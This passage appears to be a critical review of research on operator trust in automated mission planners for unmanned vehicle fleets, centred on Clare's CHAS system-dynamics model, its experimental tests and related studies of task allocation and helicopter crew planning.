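CHAS calculates utilization from the operator's search tasks, replans and other duties:

utilization = other duties + (search tasks × time to create one + replans × time per review) ÷ 120

Dividing by 120 converts the seconds spent in each two-minute period into a share of the time. Other duties include identifying targets, answering messages and approving launches. They take up 30% of the operator's time at the start and decline steadily, because most targets and messages appear early.

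The operator's contribution is then

*h* = effect of search tasks × overload factor

The overload factor stays close to one until utilization reaches 70%, then drops steeply to zero at 100%. The 70% threshold comes from earlier studies of supervisory control, but Clare chose the shape of the drop. He took the idea from Rudolph and Repenning's model of how interruptions and stress lead to disasters such as the collision of two airliners at Tenerife.

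Suppose an operator spends 25% of the time on other duties, and creates four search tasks and replans four times every two minutes. If each replan takes 15 seconds to review, utilization is 84%. With an overload factor that falls linearly from one at 70% utilization to zero at 100%, overload would cut the operator's contribution by about half. Replanning accounts for 50 percentage points of the utilization, and creating search tasks accounts for only nine because operators took an average of 2.8 seconds to create one.

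In CHAS, replanning therefore adds to the operator's workload but not to coverage, which only search tasks increase. If this operator replanned twice every two minutes instead of four times, utilization would fall to 59% and the overload would disappear, with no loss of coverage. The model also implies that an operator who never replanned would do best, but in OPS-USERS that operator's search tasks would never reach the vehicles.

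### The three feedback loops

The main loop in CHAS runs through trust. If coverage slows, the perceived rate falls and the gap between it and the expected rate widens. This lowers the planner's perceived capability, so the operator trusts it less and creates more search tasks, which speeds coverage up again. Three links reverse the direction of the change (perceived rate to gap, gap to perceived capability, and trust to search tasks). An odd number of reversals makes the loop balancing, so it keeps performance close to what the operator expects.

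The expectations loop starts the same way but passes through the expected rate. If coverage speeds up, the operator gradually comes to expect more. Higher expectations widen the gap, so trust falls, the operator creates more search tasks and coverage speeds up further. The loop is reinforcing because it contains two reversals, and it can also lower expectations. An operator who gets used to a slow search becomes satisfied with it, trusts the planner again and stops helping. Expectations change more slowly than perceptions, so the balancing effect usually comes first.

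In the overload loop, utilization above 70% reduces the operator's contribution. Coverage slows, the gap widens and trust falls, so the operator creates more search tasks, replans more often and becomes even busier. This loop has four reversals and is reinforcing. Clare ran two simulations that differed only in the operator's other duties. When utilization was around 50%, the operator's search tasks raised coverage as intended. When it stayed above 75%, the operator created more and more search tasks, but after about 150 seconds the overload outweighed their benefit. The tipping point was about 80% utilization, although the difference in final coverage was not dramatic.

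The overload loop has the wrong sign for an operator who harms the search. If the effect of the search tasks is −0.5 and the overload factor is 0.4, their product *h* is −0.2, so overload reduces the harm. At 100% utilization, the operator does no harm. Clare notes that an overloaded operator may make mistakes that reduce coverage, and left it to later research whether the factor should fall below zero. That change alone would make the problem worse, because a negative effect multiplied by a negative factor would make *h* positive, and the model would treat a harmful operator as helpful. Subtracting a penalty for overload would avoid this.

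Some of the simulated loss of trust also comes from the shrinking supply of new cells, which slows coverage during every mission. In the obedient run, the formula gives 2.9 new cells per second at the start and about 1.3 at the end. An operator who still expected 2.9 would perceive a gap of well over 50% and lose trust in a planner that was searching just as well as before. Expectations adjust in CHAS, which softens this effect but does not remove it. A real operator who could see how much of the map was still grey might well allow for the slowdown.

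### Fit to the earlier experiments

Clare fitted CHAS to the average behaviour of operators in all 60 missions, in the best 11 and in the worst 26. For each group, an optimizer adjusted six values, including the operator's initial trust, initial expectations and delays, and Clare took three others directly from the data. He then fitted a slightly altered version to data from an experiment with a higher workload, in which 31 people each carried out two ten-minute missions with prompts to replan every 30 or 45 seconds. These missions had twice as many targets, vehicles that moved five times as fast and 71% more messages.

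The table gives *R*², the share of the variation over the course of the missions that the model accounts for.

| | Coverage | Utilization | Search tasks | Replans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 missions | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Worst 26 missions | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Best 11 missions | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| High workload, prompts every 30 s | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
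| High workload, prompts every 45 s | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

The model also came within 3.3% of the final coverage in every group. But coverage can only rise, and it slows as the vehicles run out of new cells, so a model can match it without representing the operator correctly. When Clare switched off trust, workload and interventions and fitted only the planner's search speed, the coverage equation still had an *R*² of 0.99 for the obedient run.

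The columns for search tasks and replans are a better test of the theory of trust, and the fit is much weaker there. CHAS reproduced the difference in search tasks between the best and worst groups but few of the changes within a mission. Clare admits that his treatment of replanning is very simple. In the high-workload experiment, he set the replanning rate directly from the prompt interval, so an *R*² of zero there means only that a constant rate cannot match one that varies. The search-task figures of 0.78 and 0.96 are higher, but a ten-minute mission has only five two-minute periods to fit, and the optimizer could adjust about as many values.

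Clare treats the high-workload experiment as evidence for the overload loop. Operators with prompts every 30 seconds were over 70% busy for almost the whole mission and replanned more often than those with prompts every 45 seconds, but covered no more ground. CHAS reproduced the equal coverage, but it would have done so even without overload, because the faster vehicles raised the planner's own search speed to 30 cells per second. At that speed, the formula gives coverage of 98.7% after ten minutes with no contribution from the operator. Clare lists no change to the limits on the operator's contribution, and if they stayed at −1 and 2, the worst and best operators would differ by only half a percentage point. The vehicles covered nearly all the ground whatever the operators did, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether overload made the operators' search tasks less useful.

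### Search and rescue with 24 robots

The third set of data came from a different simulation, in which teams of two people supervised 24 robots searching a building for 34 victims. Each robot followed a path planner unless an operator took manual control of it. In *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust*, Fei Gao of MIT (not the Gao who worked with Lee), Clare and colleagues (2013) analyzed 144 records of individual operators in 25-minute trials, with three trials per team. Clare adapted CHAS to the same experiment, while the 2013 paper presents a simpler model with only the trust and overload loops.

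Operators spent more time on manual control in later trials. Many said in interviews that they could not trust the path planner because robots revisited explored areas and skipped others. Gao and colleagues conclude that operators lost trust and therefore took over more often. Practice is another possible explanation, since the building layout was the same in all three trials and only the victims' positions changed. Operators who knew the rooms could have steered robots more effectively whether or not they trusted the planner. The interviews support the trust explanation, but the analysis includes no trust ratings.

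The researchers then grouped the trials by how often operators used manual control. Operators who used it least found significantly fewer victims than the others. Moderate and heavy users did about equally well, but heavier users felt more time pressure. Overall workload ratings did not differ significantly, so we cannot conclude that moderate users did as well with less work.

| Use of manual control | Initial trust in the model | Trust change time | *R*² for manual control | *R*² for victims found |
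|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 90 min | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Moderate | 60% | 60 min | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| High | 15% | 30 min | 0.41 | 1.00 |

The model came within 2.3% of the final number of victims in each group after the researchers changed only these two trust settings. They chose the settings to fit each group's behaviour, assuming that people who rarely took control trusted the planner more. The good fit therefore shows only that differences in trust could have produced the results. Gao and colleagues say that other settings might fit equally well and that fitting one data set does not validate a model.

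Trust also has little time to change in these simulations. During a trial, it can move only about a quarter of the way toward perceived capability if the trust change time is 90 minutes, and a little over half if it is 30 minutes. The differences between the groups come largely from the initial trust levels the researchers gave them.

In the model, moderate and heavy users find about the same number of victims because overload cancels the benefit of the extra manual control. Diminishing returns would have the same effect, since an operator probably takes over the worst-placed robots first and the next one benefits less. The links described in the paper make the overload loop reinforcing, as in CHAS, although the paper's diagram labels it as balancing. More manual control leads to overload, which reduces the number of victims found, and the resulting loss of trust leads to more manual control.

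### Objections and Clare's replies

Trust is central to CHAS, but nobody measured it in the 60 missions Clare used to build the model. Instead, he used operators' ratings of their satisfaction with the planner's proposals, given on a scale of one to five after each mission. He divided each rating by five to get a trust score, so even a completely dissatisfied operator scored 20%. Clare argues that satisfying the operator's goals is a central part of trust. But an operator can be dissatisfied with a plan and still think it is the best available, or be satisfied with it because they have nothing to compare it with.

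More satisfied operators created fewer search tasks (a correlation of −0.39, p = 0.002). CHAS models this as an effect of trust on search tasks, but the influence could also run the other way. Operators who create many search tasks will more often see the planner leave some out, and may rate it lower for that reason. Operators gave their ratings after the mission, so the ratings don't show which came first. Clare acknowledges that correlation does not prove causation, but argues that familiarity with how people use the system can justify treating some correlations as causal. This argument is convincing for the link from search tasks to replans, because each new task calls for a replan, but less so for trust, which nobody could observe.

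The link from search tasks to coverage has a similar weakness. Skilled operators may create more tasks and also place them better. CHAS accounts for the number of tasks but not their location, so it gives a search of an unexplored inlet the same value as a search of water an aircraft has just crossed.

Clare also removed what-if queries and changes to the objective function from the final model. He kept search tasks and replans because the best and worst missions differed significantly in both. Leaving out the rest makes the model easier to understand, but in CHAS, search tasks raise coverage even when the vehicles are ignoring them because the operator has selected area coverage as the only priority.

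The fitted values seem to support Clare's theory that good operators reach a suitable level of trust sooner. Operators in the best missions had the lowest estimated initial trust and the shortest trust change time, while those in the worst missions had the lowest estimated initial expectations and the slowest perception. But different combinations of values can produce similar behaviour. For example, low initial trust and high initial expectations both lead to more search tasks, and they are hard to tell apart without trust ratings. Clare recognized this gap and collected ratings of trust, expectations and perceived performance in a later experiment, which also tested the model's predictions on new participants.

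### Simulating the operator as a queue

Earlier models of people supervising several vehicles mostly used discrete-event simulation, which represents the operator as a server with a queue of tasks that arrive at random and take a random time to finish. Wang and Kosowski compare the two methods.

| | System dynamics | Discrete-event simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Advances in equal steps | Jumps from one event to the next |
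| Chance | Usually none unless the modeller adds it | Built in |
| Trust | A quantity that changes during the mission | Implicit in how often the operator intervenes |
| Overload | Reduces the value of the operator's work | Makes tasks wait longer |
| Learning | Expectations and trust adjust | Not included |
| Data needed | Less | More |

Clare chose system dynamics because it can include quantities such as trust alongside measured ones, and because it handles delays and feedback well. However, it does not represent individual tasks. An operator in CHAS can create 2.9 search tasks every two minutes, but as a continuous flow, so the operator is never in the middle of one. If two targets appear while the operator is reviewing a plan, a discrete-event model can show how long each one waits. In CHAS they only raise average utilization, and an operator who is 60% busy never keeps a target waiting.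 CHAS is therefore more useful for studying how trust drifts over 20 minutes than for estimating how long a missile approval might be delayed, which calls for a queueing model.

The two methods could be combined, with trust changing continuously and tasks arriving one by one. Wang and Kosowski similarly recommend adding a workload curve and a trust variable like the one in CHAS to military combat simulations, which model vehicles in great detail but their operators poorly. One discrete-event model they cite made overly optimistic predictions until it included the effect of workload.

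Wang and Kosowski rebuilt CHAS from the thesis and obtained similar outputs from the same inputs. This is evidence that Clare described the model completely and that its results do not depend on a programming error. Wang and Kosowski collected no new data on operators, so their work does not test whether people behave as the equations assume. They also warn that the values in the equations are specific to the experiments Clare fitted them to, and that nearly all the research they reviewed came from the same MIT group.

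### Other models of trust

Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Mutual Trust Based Scheduling for (Semi)autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate trust from its previous value and from recent performance and faults:

*T*(now) = *A* × *T*(before) + *B*₁ × *P*(now) − *B*₂ × *P*(before) + *D*₁ × *F*(now) − *D*₂ × *F*(before)

Here *T* is the operator's trust in a robot, *P* the robot's performance, *F* its fault rate, and the other letters are constants. If *A* is one and *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal, trust rises and falls with changes in performance. The values given for the simulation, −0.5 for *B*₁ and 0.5 for *B*₂, are probably a misprint, because they would make trust fall whenever performance is above zero.

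In CHAS, an operator who loses trust intervenes more, because Clare thinks people behave this way. Wang and colleagues instead set upper and lower limits on trust and prescribe what the operator should do to stay within them. An operator who trusts a robot too much should control it manually for a while, and one who trusts it too little should leave it alone. The software schedules the operator's attention to keep trust within the limits, starting with the robot for which trust is closest to the upper limit. A second equation calculates the robot's "trust" in the operator from the operator's performance and faults. Wang and colleagues demonstrated the method in a simulation with one simulated operator and three robots.

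Their workload curve also differs from the one in CHAS, where human performance holds steady up to 70% utilization. In their model, performance peaks at a utilization that depends on task difficulty. The peak in their simulation is at 80%, and an operator who is busy 95% of the time still performs at 87% of the maximum. The same operator would contribute very little in CHAS. Designers would therefore set quite different limits on how many vehicles one person should supervise, depending on which curve they used.

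The models also make different predictions about trust when a planner gets worse and stays worse. In Gao and Lee's model, trust falls towards the planner's lower perceived capability and remains low. In the version by Wang and colleagues with equal constants, trust drops at once by an amount that depends on the change in performance, then stays at that level. In CHAS, trust falls at first, but the operator's expectations gradually fall to match the perceived performance. Once they match, the operator trusts the poor planner as much as a good one. Researchers could test these predictions by making a planner worse halfway through a long mission and asking operators to rate their trust every few minutes.

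## An experiment on operators' expectations of the planner

If CHAS is right, changing an operator's trust or expectations before a mission should change how much ground the vehicles cover. Clare used the model to predict these changes, then tested the predictions on 48 new participants. None of the predicted differences in coverage appeared across the whole group. Later accounts emphasize a result from 11 frequent video-game players, whom he compared after seeing the data.

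The participants were students and researchers at MIT aged 18 to 32, five of them with military experience. After a tutorial and 15 minutes of practice, each carried out two 20-minute missions with four vehicles and ten hidden targets. Their orders changed every five minutes, as in one mission of the earlier experiment on adjustable objective functions. Every two minutes, they rated the system's performance, the performance they expected and their trust in the planner in a pop-up window, each on a scale from one to seven.

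### Three ways to change expectations

Before the missions, 16 participants read praise of the planner, 16 read complaints about it and 16 read nothing. Each passage contained six real comments from earlier operators and a statistic, such as that 53% of those operators had disagreed with the planner's plans. Clare calls this priming. To predict its effect, he used the satisfaction ratings of the operators who wrote the comments. Those who praised the planner had been 12% more satisfied than average, and those who complained 23% less. He assumed that readers' initial trust would shift by the same percentages, although the writers had formed their opinions by using the planner and the readers had only a short text.

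During the missions, a plot compared the area covered so far, in blue, with a red line that the training materials described as the average of previous users. For half the participants the red line ended at 53.2%, the average of the worst missions in the earlier experiment, and for the other half at 76.6%, the average of the best. The true average was 61.7%. Clare assumed that the high line would raise initial expectations by 56%, the difference between the values he had fitted to the worst and best missions (4 and 6.25 cells per second). Those values were uncertain, since the same procedure had given 9.8 for all missions together.

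In one of each participant's two missions, the blue line also lagged by 120 seconds. Clare modeled this as an operator who notices changes in coverage after 130 seconds instead of 10.

### Predictions and outcomes

The table compares Clare's predictions for area coverage with the measured averages. Mouse clicks are a rough measure of how much operators intervened.

| Condition | Predicted coverage | Measured coverage | Trust during missions (1–7) | Utilization | Mouse clicks |
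|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 68.6% | 62.9% | 4.5 | 48% | 359 |
| No passage | 62.7% | 63.7% | 4.8 | 47% | 338 |
| Praise | 60.3% | 62.4% | 5.5 | 45% | 318 |
| Low reference line | 62.7% | 62.8% | 5.1 | 47% | 331 |
| High reference line | 67.5% | 63.2% | 4.8 | 46% | 345 |
| No delay | 66.1% | 60.8% | 5.0 | 47% | 342 |
| 120-second delay | 63.1% | 65.1% | 4.9 | 46% | 335 |

Clare found that no manipulation significantly affected coverage, utilization or clicks. Only the passages significantly affected trust, and only because praise raised it.

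The model predicted that operators who read complaints would cover 8.3 percentage points more ground than those who read praise, but the measured difference was 0.5 points. Even if each operator's two missions count as a single observation, the 95% confidence interval extends only to about seven points, so the data contradict the prediction.

However, the complaints had a weaker effect than Clare had assumed. Praise raised trust before the missions by 14%, close to the expected 12%. Complaints lowered it by only 6% instead of 23%, and that fall was not significant (p = 0.42). Interpolating between Clare's predictions for the trust levels he achieved gives a predicted difference in coverage of about four points. With 16 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of that size. The experiment refutes the forecast but is a weak test of the model's link between trust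 and coverage.

A 12-question trust survey at the end showed no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.371), and Clare concludes from this that the effects of priming do not last. The average scores were still in the same order, at 9.3 for the group that read complaints, 14.1 for the group that read no passage and 15.3 for the group that read praise, on a scale from −28 to 44. The effect may have persisted but become too small for the survey to detect.

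### Mistaken attacks

The complaints did have one significant, harmful effect on the missions. In 14 of the 96 missions, operators destroyed a friendly target, or a hostile one while their orders forbade it. Operators who had read complaints carried out 11 of those 14, which is about a third of their group's missions, compared with 5% of the others (p = 0.001). Each operator carried out two missions, so as few as six people may account for the eleven, and the p-value is probably somewhat too small.

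Clare thinks that the operators who distrusted the planner had less attention to spare and missed or misunderstood their orders, although distrust might be expected to make an operator check a proposed attack more carefully. They took 20 seconds to answer a question in the fifth minute, while those who had read praise took 12, and they were also slower in the eleventh minute. Their utilization was not significantly higher, so any extra effort must have gone into something it does not measure, such as watching the map for the planner's errors.

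### The reference line

The high line was meant to raise operators' expectations, widen the gap between expected and perceived performance, and so lead them to intervene more. Instead, operators who saw it reported lower expectations than those who saw the low line (5.4 compared with 5.7, p = 0.032). They also rated the system's performance lower. The gap between expected and perceived performance did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did trust or interventions.

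The clearest effect was on confidence, which averaged 2.0 out of five with the high line and 2.9 with the low one (p < 0.001). In written comments, 79% of operators with the high line described pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of the others. One operator gave up on the plot because the blue line was always below the red one. Another, who had the low line, admitted they had probably slacked off.

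Chance may explain part of the difference in expectations. The group with the low line happened to include more people who often played video games, and gamers generally gave higher ratings for expectations and performance. Clare found this imbalance but did not adjust the comparison of ratings for it.

He then reran the model with expectations 13% higher for the high line, and the new predictions fell within one standard error of the measured coverage. But the 13% is the increase in the average gap between expected and perceived performance, from 6.7% with the low line to 7.6% with the high one. Operators' expectations themselves had fallen. The better fit is a weak test of the model, because it shows that a small change in the input produces a small change in coverage.

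### The delayed plot

Coverage was higher with the delay, the opposite of what Clare had predicted. He reports that the difference was not significant (p = 0.486), but a simple t-test on the two averages gives a p-value of about 0.013. Operators kept track of targets 90.0% of the time without the delay and 85.8% with it. Clare reports a p-value of 0.968 for this difference, but a t-test gives about 0.002.

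The likely reason is that Clare's analysis adjusted for scores on a questionnaire about how people monitor their own learning. Unless the analyst first subtracts the average from each score, the adjusted test can estimate the effect of the delay on a hypothetical person who scores zero, although the lowest score in the experiment was 141.

Even so, the delay may not have caused these differences. Clare did not compare reaction times with and without the delay because the two missions contained different messages at different times. This suggests that the delay always occurred in the same mission. If so, the target positions could explain both the higher coverage and the poorer tracking. The mission could also explain why operators correctly relabelled 71% of unknown targets without the delay but only 53% with it (p = 0.003), a drop that Clare attributes to poorer situation awareness.

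The delay was also a weak manipulation. Shading on the map still showed where the vehicles had recently searched, and all 11 operators who switched the shading off switched it back on. Operators' actions and ratings did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

### Frequent video-game players

Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015), in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, report that frequent gamers tended to trust the planner too much, and that gamers primed to trust it less performed 10% better than those primed to trust it more. Across all participants, priming made no difference to coverage, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. The abstract omits this result. The magazine also reports that the researchers found the gamer result when they examined the participants more closely.

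Clare began to examine gamers after finding that people who played video games more often were less busy during the missions (a correlation of −0.45) and that the reference-line groups contained unequal numbers of gamers. None of his five hypotheses concerned gaming. He counted the 18 people who played at least weekly as gamers and the other 30 as non-gamers.

| Group | People | Area coverage | Mouse clicks |
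|---|---|---|---|
| Gamers who read praise | 6 | 59.6% | 277 |
| Gamers who read complaints | 5 | 66.0% | 381 |
| Non-gamers who read praise | 10 | 64.1% | 343 |
| Non-gamers who read complaints | 11 | 61.5% | 348 |

The coverage figures for non-gamers follow from removing the gamers' missions from the group averages. Another seven gamers and nine non-gamers read no passage.

The 10% difference is between 59.6% and 66.0%, or 6.4 percentage points. Its p-value of 0.086 was calculated as if the 22 missions were independent, although only 11 people carried them out. With one observation per person, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +18 percentage points. Clare also found a p-value of 0.046 when he included only gamers who saw the low reference line, but that comparison involves just eight people.

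Clare had also recorded the participants' age, gender, sleep, television viewing and military experience, so there were many other ways to divide them. A researcher who compares ten unrelated subgroups has about a 59% chance of finding at least one difference with a p-value of 0.086 or less by luck alone.

The gamers' behaviour does fit Clare's explanation. Those who had read complaints replanned more often than those who had read praise (p = 0.015) and created more search tasks (p = 0.036), but were not significantly busier. Operators in the best missions of the earlier experiment had behaved the same way.

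It is less clear that the complaints lowered gamers' trust. Compared with gamers who had read nothing, those who had read complaints trusted the planner about 3% more before the missions, which was not a significant difference, and those who had read praise trusted it 23% more (p = 0.009). If priming affected coverage at all, praise may have made some gamers too passive. The praise might even have done this without changing trust, because it included the comment "I usually just accepted the plan", which readers could take as advice.

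This also weakens Clare's claim that the model predicted the gamers' results accurately. His predictions of 60.3% and 68.6% were within one standard error of the measured coverage, but for the second he assumed a 23% fall in trust that did not occur. The standard errors were also large, about 2.7 points each.

The passage non-gamers read did not significantly affect their behaviour or performance. Their coverage was slightly lower after complaints than after praise, by 2.6 points, which is the opposite of the pattern among gamers. Clare also compared 15 non-gamers who had high initial trust with four who had low initial trust. The two groups covered similar areas and intervened about equally often, although CHAS predicts more interventions from people with low trust. With only four people in one group, this is weak evidence against the model. Clare suggests that gamers are used to manipulating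 automation and that the complaints prompted them to do so here, but he did not test this.

Higher trust alone does not mean that gamers trusted the planner too much. Gaming frequency correlated with trust at 0.216, explaining about 5% of the variation in trust, and had no correlation with area coverage (0.008). People who played more often also kept better track of targets. If they had generally relied on the planner too much, their missions should have gone worse in some respect.

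### Trust and the best missions

The ratings support parts of CHAS. On average, operators expected more of the system than they thought it was delivering, and the gap grew to about 10% by the end of the mission while trust fell. In a questionnaire, 42% of operators said they had lost trust over time and 17% said they had gained it. Some had lost trust when the planner left tasks unassigned or sent a vehicle along an unexpected path.

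Clare also compared the 17 missions with the highest coverage to the 15 with the lowest. Operators' trust started lower in the best missions and stayed about the same, while in the worst it started higher and fell (p = 0.006 for the difference in trend). He concludes that good operators recognized the planner's weaknesses early and that the others did so too late. But operators whose missions are going badly have more reason to lose trust, and the average level of trust did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.304). The priming comparison is better evidence of cause and effect because Clare assigned the passages that operators read. The passages praising the planner raised trust but hardly changed coverage.

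### Consequences for training and displays

Clare suggests priming operators during training, and perhaps regularly during missions, to stop gamers from trusting the planner too much. The mistaken attacks are a strong argument against using general criticism to do this, because a passage that calls the planner's decisions poor does not help operators recognize which ones are poor. Telling operators that the planner looks only four waypoints ahead would give them a reason to check distant areas without making them doubt its fuel calculations. Clare did not test this kind of training.

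Any benefit from lower trust also depends on how well the planner chooses where to search. Suppose an operator redirects an aircraft to an inlet with a 30% chance of containing a target. If the planner would have sent the aircraft to an area with a 20% chance, the intervention raises the chance of finding a target by ten percentage points. If a better planner would have chosen an area with a 40% chance, the intervention lowers it by ten. Priming operators to intervene more would therefore help with the first planner and hurt with the second.

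Clare's own simulations show the same dependence. CHAS predicts the highest coverage for OPS-USERS when initial trust is between 25% and 50%. He then simulated a planner that needs time to settle after each change, as a swarm does. Operators who began with less than 50% trust intervened so often that coverage dropped sharply.

A limit on workload would also change the recommendation. In CHAS, half of operators stay below 70% utilization throughout a mission only if initial trust is between 80% and 100%, far above the range that gives the best coverage. A trainer would have to decide whether coverage or workload matters more before choosing a target level of trust.

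A reference line on a display should show a result that operators can realistically reach, and Clare recommends testing a lower one. The line should also match the current orders. Coverage was the top priority only at the start of these missions, but the plot compared operators on coverage until the end. One operator with the low line used it sensibly by switching to tracking once the search was ahead of the average.

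### Later studies of operators' trust

Other work has also found higher trust among gamers, along with better performance. In *Video Game Experience And Gender As Predictors Of Performance And Stress*, by Lin, Wohleber and colleagues (2015), 101 people supervised several simulated UAVs for an hour. Those with more gaming experience did better on a demanding part of the surveillance task and trusted the automation more when conditions were demanding. The first OPS-USERS experiment on replan prompts, by Cummings and colleagues, had also linked gaming experience to closer collaboration with the planner and better results. Selecting operators who play video games may therefore be reasonable even if some of them need training in when to overrule the software.

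Changing trust deliberately has proved difficult. In one experiment, 22 operators of unmanned aircraft used a target identification system that was reliable for one group and unreliable for the other, but the groups' trust did not differ. Trust ratings may also predict behaviour poorly. In a study of aviators, task type and workload influenced the use of automation, and reported trust alone could not predict it. Similarly, 58% of Clare's participants said that the performance plot had changed their behaviour, but participants' recorded actions did not differ significantly between the two reference lines.

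Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) found in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that automation failures changed people's trust more than successes did. CHAS does not include this difference because it uses the same time constant whether trust is rising or falling. If the finding applies to planners, the effect of praise would fade quickly once operators saw a few bad plans, but operators who had learned to distrust a good planner would need to see many good plans before they trusted it again.

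## Replanning with other planners and larger teams

OPS-USERS operators supervised four vehicles and could not choose which vehicle did a task, although many wanted to. Other research groups have built systems that allow this choice, that accept requests in formal or everyday language, or that coordinate more than a hundred robots. Their trials with people involved three to six UAVs, while tests with larger fleets were simulations that did not measure how well an operator coped.

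### Assigning vehicles by hand

Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues let operators overrule the planner's choice of vehicle in *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments* (2015). Their planner uses max-sum, an algorithm in which UAVs and tasks exchange messages. For each choice a UAV could make, a task's message gives the best total value the other UAVs could achieve alongside it. The UAV adds up these values and picks the choice with the highest total. Max-sum can handle a task that needs two UAVs because it scores combinations of vehicles, whereas a vehicle in CBBA bids only for itself. However, computing time grows exponentially with the number of UAVs that could do the same task.

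To change an assignment, the operator clicks on a UAV and then on a task. The planner deletes every other option for that UAV and recalculates the rest of the plan. For example, if the planner had sent UAVs A, B and C to points X, Y and Z, and the operator sends A to Y instead, the planner divides X and Z between B and C. When a UAV drops out, the planner suggests a new plan, and the operator can check and edit it before putting it into effect.

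Forty people tested the system in pairs. One person planned for six simulated UAVs while the other watched their camera images for 20 hidden targets. Each pair did two runs of up to ten minutes with the planner's help and two in which they made every assignment by hand. In one run of each kind, three UAVs dropped out at unexpected times.

| Average per run | By hand, no drop-outs | With planner, no drop-outs | By hand, three drop-outs | With planner, three drop-outs |
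|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments made by hand | 27.4 | 5.7 | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| Workload rating | 28.9 | 35.2 | 31.0 | 29.9 |

Pairs still used the manual control about five times per run when they had the planner. They needed fewer mouse clicks with it, but it made no significant difference to the number of targets they found (p = 0.642). After drop-outs, pairs completed 5.9 tasks on average with the planner and 2.6 without it. That difference was significant only for tasks that sent a UAV to a single point (p = 0.041), and was just short of significant for all tasks together (p = 0.052). The standard deviation with the planner was 8.1, larger than the average, so a few very productive pairs may account for much of the gain.

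With the planner, workload was 1.1 points lower in runs where UAVs dropped out but 6.3 points higher in runs without drop-outs. The abstract's claim that the planner lowered workload is therefore true only of the runs with drop-outs. The planner's effect on workload depended significantly on whether UAVs dropped out (p = 0.024), mainly because it added work when none did. Some participants kept checking its new assignments, and some made further edits because they disagreed with what it did with the other UAVs after an edit.

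The runs with drop-outs always came second, and performance declined over the session, so fatigue may have added to the apparent effect of losing UAVs. Any fatigue affects the comparison between the planner and manual assignment less, because half the pairs used the planner first and half used it last.

Unlike the OPS-USERS comparison with an obedient operator, this experiment measured how much a planner helps people. It had no runs in which the planner worked without edits, so it cannot show whether the five or so manual assignments improved the plans.

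In interviews, participants described the same brittleness that OPS-USERS operators had noticed. The planner did not account for their task priorities or avoid areas that UAVs had already explored. Some participants prepared for drop-outs by sending two UAVs to an important area, so that one could continue if the other failed. This made a later replan less urgent but left one fewer vehicle for other tasks.

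### Proposals in a helicopter cockpit

Researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich have studied helicopter crews who plan for UAVs while flying their own mission. The UAVs scout the route and the landing sites. *The MMP* describes an early scenario in which the crew completes one order to transport troops, receives a second, and has to replan the rest of the mission.

A later version of the planner intervenes as little and as late as possible. Pilots can accept, reject or ignore its proposals. It usually suggests one step at a time, but when the mission's objective changes, it proposes a new helicopter route and new UAV tasks together. The Munich group tested it in a simulator with eight current and former military pilots, who formed four crews and flew five missions each with three UAVs.

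The crews accepted about 90% of the combined proposals that followed a change of objective. The planner normally made no suggestions before take-off, but it made some in six of the 20 missions because the pilot's workload seemed high. The pilots ignored or rejected them all. They did not want single steps from the planner once they had started on their own plan. The OPS-USERS experiments varied how often operators were prompted, but these results suggest that what the operator is doing when a prompt arrives also matters.

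Only one pilot in each crew did the planning, so the acceptance figures reflect the decisions of four people. The crews also flew no missions without the planner, so it is unclear whether the planner improved the results. They found some proposals hard to understand, especially those involving something outside the displayed part of the map.

Roth and Schulte (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, tested a more specific change of assignment, in which other units, such as a ground convoy, asked to borrow one of the crew's three UAVs. The pilot had to decide which UAV to send and where to fit the request among its other tasks. Ten military helicopter pilots did this in three ways over six short missions: working out the change by hand, looking through all the workable alternatives, or receiving the planner's best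 solution, which they could modify by choosing another UAV or another place in the sequence.

During each mission, the researchers froze the simulation and asked the pilot to mark the UAVs' positions on an empty map. The pilot also drew an area around each position to show how uncertain that position was.

| | By hand | All alternatives | One proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to handle a request | 25.2 s | 17.9 s | 16.7 s |
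| Workload (0–6) | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Error in UAV positions, relative to planning by hand | 100% | 97% | 125% |
| Area of uncertainty, relative to planning by hand | 100% | 79% | 130% |

Using a single proposal was quickest and felt easiest, but pilots then knew less about where their UAVs were. Roth and Schulte suggest that people remember a solution better if they had to work it out. Browsing the alternatives took only 1.2 seconds longer than using a proposal and did not reduce pilots' knowledge of where their UAVs were. It may therefore be the better choice when a pilot will soon have to change the plan again, although it had the highest workload rating.

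These differences are trends at best. Roth and Schulte first state that their results are not significant and then call the differences in speed and position error significant, without giving test statistics. Part of the time saved may have come from the layout of the controls, because pilots who planned by hand had to use widely spaced buttons, while the other two methods put everything in one window.

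The Munich group also tried making the planner's reasoning more visible. In *Experimental Validation Of Pilot Situation Awareness Enhancement Through Transparency Design*, Schmitt, Roth and colleagues (2018) could not confirm from pilots' ratings that trust had changed. This adds to the conflicting evidence on whether showing a planner's reasons makes people trust it more.

### Formal requests to a large fleet

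*HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for fleets of ground and aerial robots that can take new orders at any time. The planner groups the robots into teams, gives each team a sequence of tasks, and lets the team divide each task into smaller jobs. The operator can make four types of request.

| Request | Example | How the planner absorbs it |
|---|---|---|
| New mission | Deliver supplies, then survey the area | Adds the mission's steps to its search for a plan |
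| Cancellation | Drop a routine delivery | Removes the mission and discards plans that depended on it |
| New deadline or priority | Do the survey sooner | Changes the weights and penalties it uses to compare plans |
| Reassignment | Send robot 21 to help another team | Fixes that robot's place and forms the teams around it |

In OPS-USERS, search tasks correspond to the first type and adjustable goals to the third. The fourth type gives the operator direct control over vehicles, which OPS-USERS does not allow.

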